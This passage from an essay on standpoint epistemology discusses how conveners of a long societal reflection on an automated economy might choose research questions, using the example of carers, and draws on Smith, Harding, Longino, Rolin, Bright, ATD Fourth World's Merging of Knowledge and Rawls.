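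### Institutional ethnography

Smith later turned this approach into a research method, which she set out in *Institutional Ethnography* (2005). Ordinary ethnographers study a group of people, while institutional ethnographers start with a group in order to study the organizations that shape its members' days. Suppose a woman receives a state allowance for looking after her father, who has dementia. The research would go roughly as follows.

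1. Find the trouble. The researcher looks for a point where the official account and the carer's experience disagree. The allowance office says that she provides 20 hours of care a week, but she says that she can never leave the house.
2. Get a full description of the work. Smith counts as work anything that takes time and effort, whether or not anyone pays for it. The daughter mentions that she sleeps lightly, in case her father gets up and turns on the gas.
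3. Look for traces of institutions in what she says, such as forms, deadlines and official words. She says that an assessor "scored" her father.
4. Follow the traces. The researcher reads the scoring form and interviews the assessor, then the officials who designed it. The form allows a fixed number of minutes each for washing, dressing and feeding, and has no line for being on call at night.
5. Map the connections. The minutes determine the allowance, and the finance ministry uses the total to forecast spending. The officials left out the nights because they would have doubled the forecast.

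The conveners can now research why the state counts care by the task and what it would owe carers if it counted the hours they have to be available. The daughter could not have put the question this way at the start, and the officials had no reason to ask it.

The researcher doesn't need a representative sample of carers, because she is studying the form and the same form governs all of them. Three or four careful interviews may be enough to find it. But a method that follows paperwork will miss causes that leave none. If the daughter has a brother who never visits, no document will lead the researcher to him. Conveners should therefore add Smith's older question to the second step by asking who is *not* doing this work and what they do instead.

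### What people will owe carers when machines do the paid work

Planners for an economy in which machines do most paid work usually start with the people who lose their wages, and ask how to share out the income the machines produce. Starting from the daughter's day leads to other questions, because her father will still need washing and will still wake at night after the last office has closed.

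Her brother used to say that he couldn't help because of his job, which he no longer has. If he starts to take turns, the old division of care did depend on paid work. If he doesn't, paid work was only an excuse, and abolishing it will give him forty free hours a week and her none. An automated economy could then distribute income equally but free time more unequally than before.

Many allowances for carers are meant to replace earnings they have given up. When nobody has earnings to give up, that reason for paying them disappears, though carers still have work to do. Conveners would have to ask whether carers should get more than an equal share when nobody else has to work, and why. They would also have to ask whether a father may refuse a machine that could watch him at night, and whether his daughter must then stay up.

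The long reflection is the kind of work that Smith says care frees people to do. Ord pictures a conversation that people may join if they wish, but a carer who can't leave the house may want to join and be unable to. So one question her life raises about the inquiry itself is who looks after her father while she takes part.

Nobody has lived in such an economy, so conveners would have to begin with the nearest cases, such as retired couples. Neither partner has a job, and researchers can measure how much of the housework shifts from one partner to the other.

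### A vote or an analysis

If three or four interviews are enough to produce a research question, other carers may object that the question isn't theirs. Most might prefer the conveners to study the size of the allowance. The conveners have to decide what counts as the group's perspective.

In *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology* (2024), the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright defines a marginalized group's standpoint democratically, as the view on a question that would win a majority vote among all those affected and marginalized. Anyone who wants to speak for the group has to find out by sustained inquiry what its members do and say. Bright draws on the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who criticized "car window sociology", in which an observer passes through a place and then explains its people. Bright's ideal leader resembles a good union representative, who argues for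 the members' view even when she privately disagrees.

Bright therefore drops the achievement thesis, the claim that people must gain a standpoint through struggle. In a passage quoted in Milanovich's *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* (2025), he complains that achieving a standpoint tends to mean agreeing with "what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". Conveners who accept only critical understanding could exclude every carer whose views differ from those of sociologists, and then report that carers in general agree with sociologists.

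He also uses Condorcet's jury theorem to argue that the majority will often be right. The theorem concerns people who vote independently on a question with two possible answers. If each has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority of 101 voters is right about 84 percent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 voters more than 99 percent of the time. But if each has only a 45 percent chance, the majority of 101 is right about 16 percent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 almost never. So whether the theorem supports his view depends on whether oppression leaves people slightly better or slightly worse than a coin toss on the question at hand, and on whether their errors are independent.

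Milanovich's main objection is that oppression can distort the beliefs that people would vote on. In an example from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, a woman in rural India has a violent partner and has come to believe, after talking with her community, that such violence is normal. If most women around her agree, then on Bright's account their standpoint is that the violence is normal, and a leader who follows that account may not say otherwise. Condorcet's theorem also fails in this situation, because the women got the belief from each other.

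Milanovich also objects that counting beliefs doesn't explain where they came from. In a case borrowed from Toole, a student who uses a wheelchair fills in a survey on access to her college, a high-rise building in Manhattan. She reports that it is inaccessible and suggests improvements, whereas a non-disabled student thinks access seems fine. Her answers are better, but Milanovich denies that they amount to a standpoint. To reach one, she would have to examine how she came to give them. For instance, she is unlikely to ask the college to rebuild the campus, because she knows what administrators will pay for. She may feel ashamed of her body and come to see that the shame comes from other people's standards. She may also discover that trans students need the same safe bathrooms that she does. If wheelchair users only voted, they would probably recommend buttons for the doors without examining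 any of this.

The obvious reply is to ask who decides that a belief is distorted, and how they know that their own beliefs aren't. Milanovich answers in a footnote that recognizing oppression is a job for many people together, and admits that nobody has an undistorted position from which to do it. This won't reassure anyone who shares Bright's worry about elites. Milanovich also argues that an achieved standpoint stays open to revision, and that a standpoint that fails to represent the group's experience fails as an account of the facts. The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear, especially since Bright allows that his own view needs some minimal validation by the group, which might count as a kind of achievement.

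A simpler problem with the vote is that it can't be used to draft questions, because people vote on propositions and the conveners don't have any at this stage. Nobody could have voted on the missing line in the assessor's form before somebody noticed it was missing. Bright's method is more useful once there are questions to choose between. Conveners could let a small minority of a group, perhaps one member in twenty, put a question on the agenda, and let the majority rank the questions but not remove any.

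They should also avoid wording that treats members as mistaken. Asking "Why do these women accept violence?" assumes an answer to the dispute between Bright and Milanovich. They could instead ask "What happens to a woman here who leaves?", which leaves the dispute open and which women who think the violence normal can help to answer. If the researchers' analysis still differs from what most members believe, the conveners can publish the majority view beside it, so that readers can see who holds each view.

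### Whether outsiders can do this work

In practice, professionals will write most of the drafts, and some now think they shouldn't try. The philosopher Kate Manne wrote in *Down Girl*, her book on misogyny, that she concentrated on straight, white women because her own privileged position would inevitably lead her to make a mess of anything wider. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, calls the underlying belief the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. It holds that socially dominant people can never know some important things about other people's oppression.

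The thesis follows from two claims that standpoint theorists often make:

1. Only people in a marginalized social location can reach the corresponding standpoint.
2. People without that standpoint will fail to understand important things.

Tilton keeps the second claim and rejects the first, comparing two white feminists of the 1970s. Susan Brownmiller's influential 1975 book explained rape as a means of controlling women but, as Angela Davis later pointed out, also relied on the racist myth that Black men are especially likely to rape. Gerda Lerner had already criticized that myth in 1972 and explained how it also harmed Black women. Brownmiller's social location helps to explain her mistake, but it can't have made the mistake unavoidable, because Lerner shared that location and didn't make it.

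Tilton also objects to what the thesis would mean in practice. If only people who suffer several kinds of oppression can study how these combine, all the work falls on them, and few of them get a post that would let them do it. Those who do have gained some privilege by then, so the thesis implies that their understanding should be getting worse too. Tilton still thinks outsiders may sometimes have moral reasons not to do this work. Privileged scholars could, for instance, build careers on studying the oppression that keeps other people out of universities. Tilton and Toole describe a journalist who offered a story about Blackness to Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a philosophy professor, because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022) summarizes his objection that this kind of deference gives disproportionate power to the elite members of oppressed groups. Conveners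 create the same problem when they invite the best-connected carer and then believe whatever she says.

The work Tilton has in mind is fairly ordinary and includes reading what marginalized people have written about oppression, questioning stereotypes, talking with the people concerned, and thinking about how the dominant ideology affects one's own thought. On her account, a standpoint comes in degrees, so someone who does some of this work will tend to understand more than someone who does none.

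Doing some of it can also make people overconfident. The philosopher Mariana Ortega describes white feminists who cite a few women of color, sincerely wish them well, and still write about them inaccurately. She calls this "loving, knowing ignorance". Her remedy is long and close involvement in other people's lives. Tilton considers this too demanding for most people, and unnecessary because the aim is to understand how oppression works, not to experience the world as someone else does. But Tilton still thinks meeting people in person is important, because they can correct an outsider in a way that a book can't.

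Tilton leaves open how to judge whether a person has done enough. Conveners therefore can't certify that their drafters understand, so they have to show the drafts to people who can find the mistakes.

### Merging of Knowledge

The anti-poverty movement ATD Fourth World has worked on this problem since the early 1990s. Its method, Merging of Knowledge, brings together people in poverty, academics, and practitioners such as social workers and teachers. The method's largest use so far is an international study that the movement began with the University of Oxford in 2016. The United Nations had called for an end to poverty "in all its forms" and set a target of halving poverty in all its dimensions, without saying what the dimensions were. In a discussion recorded in ATD Fourth World's *The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty* (2021), one of the coordinators traces the idea for the study to an earlier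 project in which people in poverty in twelve countries evaluated the previous UN goals.

*The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty* (Bray, De Laat and colleagues, 2019) reports the results from Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, the United Kingdom and the United States. The peer groups had 1,091 participants: 665 adults and children in poverty, 262 practitioners and 164 academics. The procedure had seven stages.

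1. Form mixed teams. Each national research team had nine to fifteen members, including four to six with direct experience of poverty. Experienced volunteers from the movement supported anyone new to research.
2. Meet separately. Each team set up between 13 and 38 peer groups, which contained only people in poverty, only practitioners or only academics. Most met for up to two days. They listed characteristics of poverty and sorted them into dimensions, often with visual techniques such as marking on the outline of a body where poverty affects it.
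3. Summarize separately. The team members in poverty summarized the reports of the groups in poverty, and the practitioners and academics did the same for theirs. They could rename dimensions or create new ones, but they could not drop any characteristic that a group had listed.
4. Merge the summaries. The whole team agreed on one list and noted what remained open. In France, each side told the others what had changed its mind, what it wanted to argue about and what was missing.
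5. Take the results back. Across the six countries, 280 people discussed the merged lists at events of two or three days, and the teams revised them.
6. Compare countries. In September 2018, 32 delegates spent a week on the roughly 70 dimensions that the teams had found. Delegates from rich and poor countries worked apart at first, and were surprised at how similar their lists turned out to be.
7. Check the text. Five coordinators from Oxford and ATD Fourth World drafted the international report, and the national teams approved it.

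The groups meet separately so that each can work out its view before having to defend it to the others. Harding quotes the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins on the same point. Collins wanted Black women at the center of Black feminist thought, but also thought they needed dialogue with other groups, in a coalition of autonomous groups.

The delegates agreed on nine dimensions of poverty. Three were familiar: a lack of decent work, insufficient and insecure income, and material and social deprivation. The other six had rarely figured in policy discussions:

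- disempowerment
- suffering in body, mind and heart
- struggle and resistance, which covers the skill and effort that people put into surviving and helping each other
- institutional maltreatment, in which public bodies ignore, humiliate or harm people in poverty
- social maltreatment by other people
- unrecognized contributions

A long reflection could use this result directly. An income funded by machines' earnings would address most of what the three familiar dimensions describe. It might do little to stop officials from humiliating claimants, or to help the parent in Britain who said that when the state takes a child away, people recognize the action "but not the suffering". Conveners who used only the older measures could wrongly conclude that automation had ended poverty.

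Academics can find some of these dimensions by themselves, though. An article from MPPN, a network of governments and agencies that measure poverty, notes that the six dimensions resemble five "missing dimensions" that an Oxford research group named in 2007, including empowerment and freedom from shame. But academics had not got them into the official figures, where Merging of Knowledge has had some success. France's statistics office added questions about institutional maltreatment to a national survey, and according to *The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty*, ATD Fourth World's summary of a later webinar, people in poverty helped to devise them.

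It is also hard to tell how much the method contributed. The best comparison is with the World Bank's *Voices of the Poor*, for which researchers consulted more than 20,000 poor people in 23 countries around 1999. Its field guide gave interviewers a list of topics and told them to raise certain ones, including security, if nobody else did. Security was then among the main components of well-being in the results, and nothing like struggle and resistance was. In the later study, where people in poverty helped to define and sort the categories, struggle and resistance was among the main components and security was not. We would expect this difference if the people who draft the questions shape the findings. But the two studies were almost twenty years apart and mostly in different countries, and the World Bank's fieldwork took three months while the later study's took more than two years. A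 fairer test would give a team of academics as much time as the later study had.

*Applying 'Merging of Knowledge' in Tanzania* (Wetengere, Bray and colleagues, 2024) describes one team of six members in poverty, three practitioners and three academics. The members in poverty believed that professors knew everything, and at first they often accepted whatever the professors said. Most of the agreement in the early meetings would therefore have been worthless as evidence of what they thought. The practitioners looked down on the people in poverty and were afraid of the academics. The academics dominated the discussions and used English words that the others didn't know, and one professor refused to join.

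Wetengere and colleagues say that training for all three groups, time, and a companion for each participant in poverty overcame these problems. Three of the four had worked on the study, so they are insiders, though unusually frank ones. They cite an evaluation by another researcher, Osinski, which recommends analyzing how power develops within the process so that the research doesn't reproduce the inequalities outside it.

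Conveners who copy the method should plan for its practical difficulties. The Tanzanian team relied on village and street leaders to identify who was poor, and such leaders may leave out people they dislike. The project paid participants in Tanzania but could not pay those in France, who might have lost their benefits as a result. Policymakers and government officials had no peer groups, so the people who run the institutions were not there to explain how those institutions work. Under Smith's method, a researcher would have interviewed these officials.

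### Examining the conveners

Osinski's recommendation is close to Harding's strong reflexivity. Since shared beliefs can enter at any stage of research, an audit of the conveners can go stage by stage. The audit might look like this in the inquiry about carers.

| Stage | What the conveners publish | A belief this might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Every question proposed, and who rejected it | Families sort out night care among themselves |
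| Defining terms | Earlier drafts of each definition | Work is what an employer pays for |
| Designing the study | Who pays, who decides, and when meetings take place | Anyone can get away for an afternoon |
| Collecting evidence | Whom they failed to reach, and in which languages they tried | A carer who doesn't reply has no complaint |
| Interpreting it | Disagreements in the team, and who gave way | Daughters do this because they want to |
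| Stopping | When they stopped, and why | The experts agree, so there is nothing left to find |
| Reporting | Who wrote the final text, and what they cut | Readers will mostly be officials |

The conveners should also disclose what they stand to gain. Harding observes that people who do research for a living receive a disproportionate share of the benefits of the society they are trying to explain. A list of grants and shareholdings covers only part of this. In an inquiry about care, the conveners should say who looks after their own children and parents. A man whose sister takes care of their mother benefits if people go on thinking of care as a private family matter, and no ordinary declaration of interests would mention it. (Where a company that develops AI convenes the inquiry, its commercial stake in the answers belongs here too.)

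Harding's account requires the examination to start from lives that the conveners' own community has marginalized. For a panel of professors, this suggests examiners such as their office cleaners, or former study participants who never learned the results, more than colleagues from another department. Lidal Dror's point about false consciousness also applies to these examiners, so they need time and research help as much as any group on the starting list.

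The examiners also need independence. If the conveners choose them, they will tend to choose people they find easy to talk to, who are likely to be the elite that Táíwò warns about. The groups on the starting list could choose half of the examiners, and a lottery among the groups' members could choose the rest. The conveners should hand over the whole budget at the start, so that they can't cut it after a hostile report. The experience in Tanzania suggests that examiners should first meet without any professors in the room, and that anyone who wants a companion there should have one. The examiners should see drafts and minutes as well as the finished report, and publish their findings without needing the conveners' approval. The conveners would then have to answer each finding before moving to the next stage.

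An examination can have all these features on paper and still be a formality. A common sign is a statement in which the conveners list their race, sex and class but name no decision they made differently as a result. Tilton describes how acknowledging one's limits can earn a person credit for awareness while their ignorance harms others. Another sign is that the examiners arrive after the conveners have settled the questions, so they can comment only on the wording. The minutes may also show that nobody from the listed groups ever disagreed with an expert, which in Tanzania was a symptom of fear.

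Conveners could count how many draft questions the examination changed, but a low count may mean that the drafts were good or that the examiners were too polite to object. An outside body could find out which by telling the examiners that some drafts will be planted, then adding a few questions with an obvious bias, such as "How can society help daughters to care for longer?" Examiners who feel free to object should catch most of them. If they catch only one in five, they probably don't feel free to object or haven't had enough time, and their approval of the other drafts is very weak evidence that those drafts are good.

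## Judging answers when starting points conflict

Suppose the conveners' questions have passed the examiners' review and answers begin to come in. A disabled man hires his own carers with public money and needs help through the night, at times he chooses. One carer came from abroad on a visa that ties her to the job, and she wants higher pay and unbroken sleep. Both of their lives belong on the list of starting points. Researchers who start from his life may conclude that disabled people need more control over their care, while those who start from hers may conclude that employers already have too much control.

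Harding expects starting points to conflict. She points out that negotiators, domestic workers, wives and mothers are used to thinking from opposed lives. But a domestic worker who understands both sides still has to decide whether her employer owes her for last night. Harding asks which feminist accounts are less partial and distorted than others, but gives no rule for deciding.

### The bias paradox

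Some critics think that she could not give one. The philosopher Louise Antony named the problem the bias paradox in 1993. Heikes (2004), in *The bias paradox*, traces it to two commitments that are hard to combine: feminists reject the ideal of impartial objectivity, but they also want to assert that women's oppression is real. Engqvist (2020), in *The Bias Paradox*, sets it out as an argument:

1. All knowledge is situated, so it depends on the knower's social circumstances.
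2. Some standpoints are less partial and less distorted than others.
3. If some standpoints are less distorted than others, then not all knowledge is situated.
4. So not all knowledge is situated, which contradicts the first claim.

The idea behind the third step is that only a neutral judge could rank standpoints, and a neutral judge's knowledge would not be situated. Engqvist also gives a weaker version, in which some standpoints may well be less distorted but nobody can know which. This version contains no strict contradiction, but it is a bigger problem for conveners, who have to decide which answer to believe. Answering Longino's circularity argument does not solve the problem, because people who agree on whose lives to start from can still disagree about the results.

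### Claims that stand until someone challenges them

Kristina Rolin denies that judging answers requires a neutral position. In *The Bias Paradox in Feminist Standpoint Epistemology* (2006), she responds to the bias paradox with a contextualist theory of justification. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she attributes the paradox to foundationalism, the view that justification must end in basic beliefs, which in this case would have to be independent of anyone's social position.

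The alternative comes from the philosopher Michael Williams. Rolin (2011), in *Contextualism in Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, introduces it through an old skeptical argument that anyone who has to give a reason for every reason must go on forever, argue in a circle, or stop at something undefended. Williams adds another possibility, that people are entitled to hold a belief by default, without giving reasons, provided they accept a duty to defend or revise it when somebody challenges it properly. The challenger also has a duty to give grounds for thinking that the belief is false or that people acquired it in an unreliable way, rather than just asking "How do you know?"

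Suppose the conveners assume that a carer who sleeps at her employer's house is not working. They keep that assumption until she produces a diary showing that he woke her four times a night. They then assume that she recorded the times correctly, unless the employer produces contrary evidence, such as a record from his call button. The conveners still rely on assumptions, as everyone does, but they have given up a false one for a reason that the employer can check as well as the carer can. They can call her account of the nights less distorted than theirs because it has survived a challenge that theirs did not. Rolin argues that contextualism also turns the epistemic advantage thesis into a testable hypothesis.

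The difficulty is deciding which beliefs to accept by default. People like the conveners are rarely woken for work, so the conveners assumed that a sleeping carer is off duty. A society will tend to accept what it already believes by default, so the people with the least time and money have to collect the evidence against it. Rolin leaves the study of how the burden of proof shifts, and how power affects this, to later work. Conveners could reduce the burden by treating one documented case as a sufficient challenge, then paying for the rest of the research themselves.

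Engqvist worries instead that justification may have too little connection with reality if it depends only on the context and the challenges that happen to come up. For example, in a country where no carer dared to keep a diary, everybody could be justified in believing that carers sleep through the night, even if they don't.

Engqvist prefers to distinguish two kinds of justification. A belief is subjectively justified if it fits with the person's other beliefs. It is objectively justified if it also rests on the kind of grounds that lead to true beliefs. In his example, a company asks its staff whether skin color affects a person's chance of becoming chief executive. Magnus, a white manager from a rich family, says no because he knows his colleagues and is sure that none of them would discriminate. Henry, a cleaner of color who went to a poor school, says yes because he knows that many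 people of color never get the education the job requires. Both beliefs are subjectively justified, but only Henry's is objectively justified. Engqvist takes the situated knowledge thesis to be about subjective justification and the epistemic advantage thesis to be about objective justification, so the two theses don't contradict each other.

This seems right, since every temperature reading comes from a particular thermometer, yet some thermometers are more accurate than others. But Engqvist's answer to the weaker version of the paradox is less convincing. Magnus's belief fits with everything else he believes, so he cannot tell that he is the one who is wrong. Readers can tell only because Engqvist supplies the fact about schools. Engqvist explicitly leaves open who has the advantage in real cases, and he assumes a reality independent of us, which many anti-realists would not grant in ethics.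 His argument gives conveners a reason to think that one answer can be better than another, but they need something like Rolin's challenges to find out which one is better.

### Longino's four norms

Challenges work only if people can make them and others have to respond. Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, starts from the fact that evidence supports a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. Four wakings a night are evidence of night work only if getting up to turn somebody over in bed counts as work. Values enter research through such assumptions, and people seldom notice their own, so she makes objectivity depend on how a whole community handles criticism. She proposes four norms:

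- *Public venues.* People need somewhere to publish criticism, and it should carry about as much weight as original research.
- *Uptake of criticism.* Each side has to be willing to change its views in response, and may not merely tolerate dissent.
- *Public standards.* Critics must appeal to at least some standards that the community recognizes, and these are open to criticism too.
- *Tempered equality of intellectual authority.* No view may prevail because its supporters are rich or powerful, although expertise can count.

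Disputes like the one about night care have really happened. In 2013 the United States extended minimum wage and overtime rules to most home care workers, and some disability organizations objected that states would cut people's hours of care instead of paying more. Suppose the man receives $1,400 a week and buys 100 hours of care at $14 an hour. If the wage rises to $17.50 and his budget stays the same, he can buy only 80 hours, so he loses two and a half eight-hour nights a week.

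The conveners need to address equality first, because the disabled man can dismiss his migrant assistant, and she could then lose her right to stay in the country. What she says in front of him is therefore poor evidence of what she thinks. The conveners could persuade the immigration authorities to let her change employers, or they could take her evidence anonymously. He is vulnerable too, since he may need her help to get to the meeting, and the officials who set his budget may be listening. The meeting has to fit around her night work and provide him with a hoist and an assistant other than her.

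Once both can speak freely, uptake settles much of the dispute. If he says that she sleeps most of the night, she can show him the diary, and he has to answer it. She has to drop her claim that he could pay more once he shows her the budget. They also share some standards, for example that nobody should work for nothing or have to wait hours to use a toilet. They may notice that neither of them chose the figure of $1,400. With $1,750, he could pay the higher wage for all 100 hours. So the argument about price is largely with the finance ministry and the taxpayers, who then have to justify their figure in the same forum. Some of the argument about control goes away too, since he can decide who touches him and when he gets up while still giving her a month's notice of her shifts.

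Even measurement involves choosing whom to protect from error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) describes Torsten Wilholt's argument that researchers balance different kinds of error according to how bad they think each would be. If a night counts as work only when the carer gets up twice, she can lose a night's pay when the diary omits a waking, and whoever pays her can overpay when it includes one that never happened. Conveners can publish findings under several thresholds so readers can see how much the results depend on that choice.

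Suppose now that there is no more money and no second carer. He wants her to come when he calls at three in the morning, and she wants to sleep. The two sides disagree about how much of her sleep his freedom is worth, and each may be able to meet every challenge the other raises. Longino does not require people to give up an assumption merely because critics have shown that it lacks firm support. They need only hold it less confidently, unless it conflicts with accepted data or with the community's own values, aims or other assumptions.

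In science she can accept this outcome, because some natural processes may need several partial accounts that don't fit together. Some biologists can hold the environment constant to study what genes contribute to development, while others do the reverse. But a carer can't follow two rotas on the same night. Bright's majority vote doesn't help either, because it identifies the view of one marginalized group and this conflict is between two. Conveners need a separate rule for such cases, perhaps arbitration or a trial period, and should report that they decided the outcome rather than discovered it.

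Evidence might help researchers make a little more progress. Rolin, in *Philosophy of Science*, describes Elizabeth Anderson's proposal to assess value judgments by their fruitfulness. One value judgment is more fruitful than another if it leads researchers to a wider range of evidence that could count for or against any side. Researchers who view care as a job like any other study pay and accidents, while those who view it as part of the disabled person's own life study who decides when he goes to bed. Researchers can see which view leads to a wider range of evidence, but as Miriam Solomon points out, this test measures how useful a value is to research, not whether it is morally correct.

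Other critics think Longino's norms are too even-handed. Kristen Intemann and Janet Kourany object that the norms give feminist values no priority over anti-feminist ones, and Daniel Hicks objects that a racist minority could demand a hearing for the sake of greater objectivity. Rolin replies that getting a hearing is only the first step. Longino argues that creationists satisfy the norm of public venues but fail the other three, for instance because they don't respond to criticism or treat non-believers as equals. An agency that claimed migrants were naturally suited to night work would probably fail in the same way. But Rolin's confidence depends partly on a wider society in which debates about values are common and feminist arguments are available. In a society without such arguments, the agency's claim might pass as common sense.

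Solomon and Alan Richardson object that Longino has no empirical evidence that her norms lead to truth or successful theories, and that most early modern science would not have met them. Rolin concedes that such evidence may be hard to find, but defends the norms as requirements of responsible justification, which she considers an aim of science in its own right. Solomon also cites research on groupthink, in which people suppress their doubts under pressure from colleagues. Rolin answers that scientific communities are more dispersed than small teams and so less at risk. Her answer is reasonable for physics but not for a panel of twelve carers and employers in one room. Conveners could run several panels, keep them apart until each has reached its conclusions, and then look at where the conclusions differ.

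### Preferences that have adapted to deprivation

Suppose the carer says she doesn't want a day off. She may have adapted her wishes to what she can get, which philosophers call an adapted preference. The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after a great famine, in which almost half the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Widows there were among the most deprived people, so researchers who relied on these answers would have directed medical help to the men.

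This idea is easy to abuse because it lets outsiders dismiss anything a poor person says. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticized its use against disabled people who say they are content with their lives. Rolin's model suggests a fairer approach. A stated preference stands by default, and anyone who calls it adapted has to give specific grounds, beyond the speaker's poverty, for thinking it arose unreliably. The carer may refuse a day off because she has forgotten what one is like, or because she has worked out that she can't pay her son's school fees without the seventh day's wages. In the second case, she is responding sensibly to pay that is too low.

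The conveners could test the answers of carers who say they don't want a day off by offering 50 of them a regular paid one for three months, with the right to go back to their old hours. If 40 keep it, their first answers were a poor guide to what they would choose with better options. If most go back to their old hours to earn more, the conveners will have learned something about how wages affect the choice. The result won't be conclusive, because people can get used to a new arrangement as well as an old one. But John Stuart Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both, and the carers in the trial will have experienced both arrangements.

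A trial is impossible when a choice is irreversible. If a community says it does not want to live longer or leave the Earth, and someone gives good reason to think it has merely stopped hoping, conveners should record the preference and the doubt together and keep both options open, because the doubt does not entitle others to decide for the community.

### Where the method belongs in a long reflection

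In a society-wide reflection, the conveners also have to decide when the method applies and how much power it has.

Harding's argument is strongest on the choice of problems, which is a reason to give the method **a binding first stage**. People from the groups on the starting list would set the agenda, and everyone else would work within it. Nobody could then limit these groups to commenting on the wording. But a group missing from the list at that stage would be shut out of everything that followed, as would questions on which the method has little to offer, such as the choice between the total view and its rivals. Groups in conflict might also make deals. For example, the disabled employers could agree not to ask about neglect by carers if the carers agreed not to ask about unpaid nights. Conveners would see these failures if people complained late that subjects were missing from the agenda,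 if no questions embarrassed anyone on the list, or if people who reject the premise left.

With **a reserved share of the agenda**, the groups on the list would choose, say, 30 of every 100 questions. This limits the damage if disadvantaged positions reveal less than Harding thinks, and it makes Rolin's hypothesis testable. The conveners could hide the source of each question from a mixed panel, which would record how often an answer overturned something its members had taken for granted. Rates of 30 percent for the reserved questions (9 of 30) and 10 percent for the others (7 of 70) would be a reason to enlarge the share. The test would be imperfect, because the panel would miss errors that all its members share. The main danger is that a separate group of researchers could answer the reserved questions while everybody else carried on as before. Conclusions about automation in the open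 part of the agenda would then never mention findings about carers in the reserved part, and the reserved questions would get the smallest budgets.

People who doubt Harding's theory would probably find **a review that can reopen conclusions** easiest to accept. Reviewers from the listed groups could reopen any conclusion by giving grounds to think it depends on an unexamined assumption. This fits Longino's view that a community accepts its assumptions only provisionally, since later critics may find faults that nobody could see before. But a review happens after the data are collected. If researchers have defined work as whatever an employer pays for, they have no data on unpaid nights, and the reviewers would have to repeat the study. People who dislike a conclusion could also use reviews to delay it. Repeated requests for data that nobody collected would suggest that reviews come too late,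 and repeated challenges without new reasons would suggest that people are using them to delay. If hardly any challenges succeed, the conveners should find out whether the conclusions were sound or the reviewers lacked the means to contest them.

A reserved share combined with a review looks best for a long reflection, because the review can catch some of what the agenda missed, and neither the share nor the review requires everyone to accept Harding's theory. To be useful, the review must finish before anyone takes an irreversible step. A binding first stage makes more sense in a narrow inquiry like the one on night care, where the listed groups include most of the people affected.

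### The liberal objection

A libertarian or a religious traditionalist might still ask why a procedure for all of humanity should depend on a contested theory of oppression. John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) is the best-known basis for this kind of complaint. Rawls thought that free people will always reasonably disagree about religion, philosophy and how to live, so when they settle the constitution and basic questions of justice, they owe each other reasons that all of them could reasonably accept. He called this public reason. Many reasonable people do not accept that the oppressed understand society better than others, so by this standard nobody should build that claim into an institution with power over people who reject it.

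Rawls did not apply the requirement to give public reasons to what he called the background culture, which includes universities, churches and clubs. A seminar can therefore start from carers' lives without having to justify Harding's method to outsiders. But conveners who decide what humanity must think about before it settles other star systems have far more power than a seminar, so they owe public reasons.

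In explaining why reasonable people disagree, Rawls says that how we assess evidence and weigh values depends partly on our whole experience of life, which differs from person to person. This is close to the situated knowledge thesis. A libertarian who accepts Rawls's claim and wants to avoid irreversible mistakes has a reason to fund questions from people whose experience the conveners lack, whatever she thinks about oppression.

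Rawls also held that inequalities in wealth and position are just only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. He identified the least advantaged mainly by income and wealth, so conveners could look for them without Harding's theory, but they would end up with a different list. To keep his theory simple, Rawls assumed a society that people enter only by birth, and he set aside the most severe disabilities and their extra costs. The simplest version of a Rawlsian list would therefore omit the migrant carer, and her employer might look comfortably off because the cost of the help he needs to get out of bed wouldn't be counted.

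A standpoint theorist can answer that public reason isn't neutral, because what seems reasonable to everyone depends on who has taken part in the conversation. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), for example, largely took for granted that families are just. Susan Moller Okin objected in 1989 that he had ignored how families divide paid and unpaid work between women and men, and in 1997 he responded with a discussion of justice in the family. Rawls was careful and fair-minded, but it still took a critic who began with women's lives to raise the question. Okin did, however, make her case with reasons a liberal could accept.

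Conveners can divide the work the same way, taking questions from Harding's starting points and requiring public reasons for any answer that binds people. A standpoint theorist would lose something, because public reasons support reserving a share of places for neglected experience of many kinds, but not giving more places to the most oppressed.

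## Keeping the starting points right as hierarchies change

In thirty years, the disabled employer and his migrant carer may no longer belong on the starting list. Governments could give carers visas that no employer controls, and a machine could turn the man over at night. Other people would then be near the bottom of society, perhaps in a hierarchy nobody has thought of yet. If the conveners still reserved 30 of every 100 questions for the groups they chose at the start, they would be favoring people who no longer had any special reason to notice what others miss.

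Most research projects end before hierarchies change enough to matter, but a long reflection may last for generations. The conveners can't count on noticing the change, because their list of starting points determines which questions they study and so affects which inequalities they hear about.

### How a list goes out of date

Sometimes a listed group gains power. During the South African War of 1899 to 1902, the British army burned Boer farms and held the families in camps, where more than 20,000 people died, most of them children. An inquiry in 1902 would have had good reason to start from Boer lives. In 1948 the party of Afrikaner nationalism, which drew much of its support from the Boers' descendants, won an election and began to build apartheid. Conveners who had kept the old list would by then have been taking their questions from the people who ran the hierarchy. (They would have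 needed Black South Africans on the list from the beginning. Thousands of them died in separate camps, and far fewer people took notice.)

A new hierarchy can also appear without anybody naming it. In 1990 there was no reason to list people without internet access as a starting point, since almost nobody had it. Thirty years later some offices accepted applications only online, and a person without a connection could miss a payment she was entitled to. Her own life might have changed very little in those years, while other people had come to rely on the internet.

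The reflection can also create new hierarchies. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill suggests that the reflection might require international rules to stop any one country from becoming so populous that it could dominate the others. A country at its limit would have to turn people away, and the reflection would be the cause of their disadvantage. MacAskill also values fairly free migration because where people move is some evidence of which societies are better, and the people turned away could not give that evidence. If a society made moral argument its main business, people who argue well would gain status, and so would anyone the conveners recognized as a spokesperson for a listed group. The conveners would be badly placed to see these hierarchies because they would be at the top.

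### Bar On and other critics

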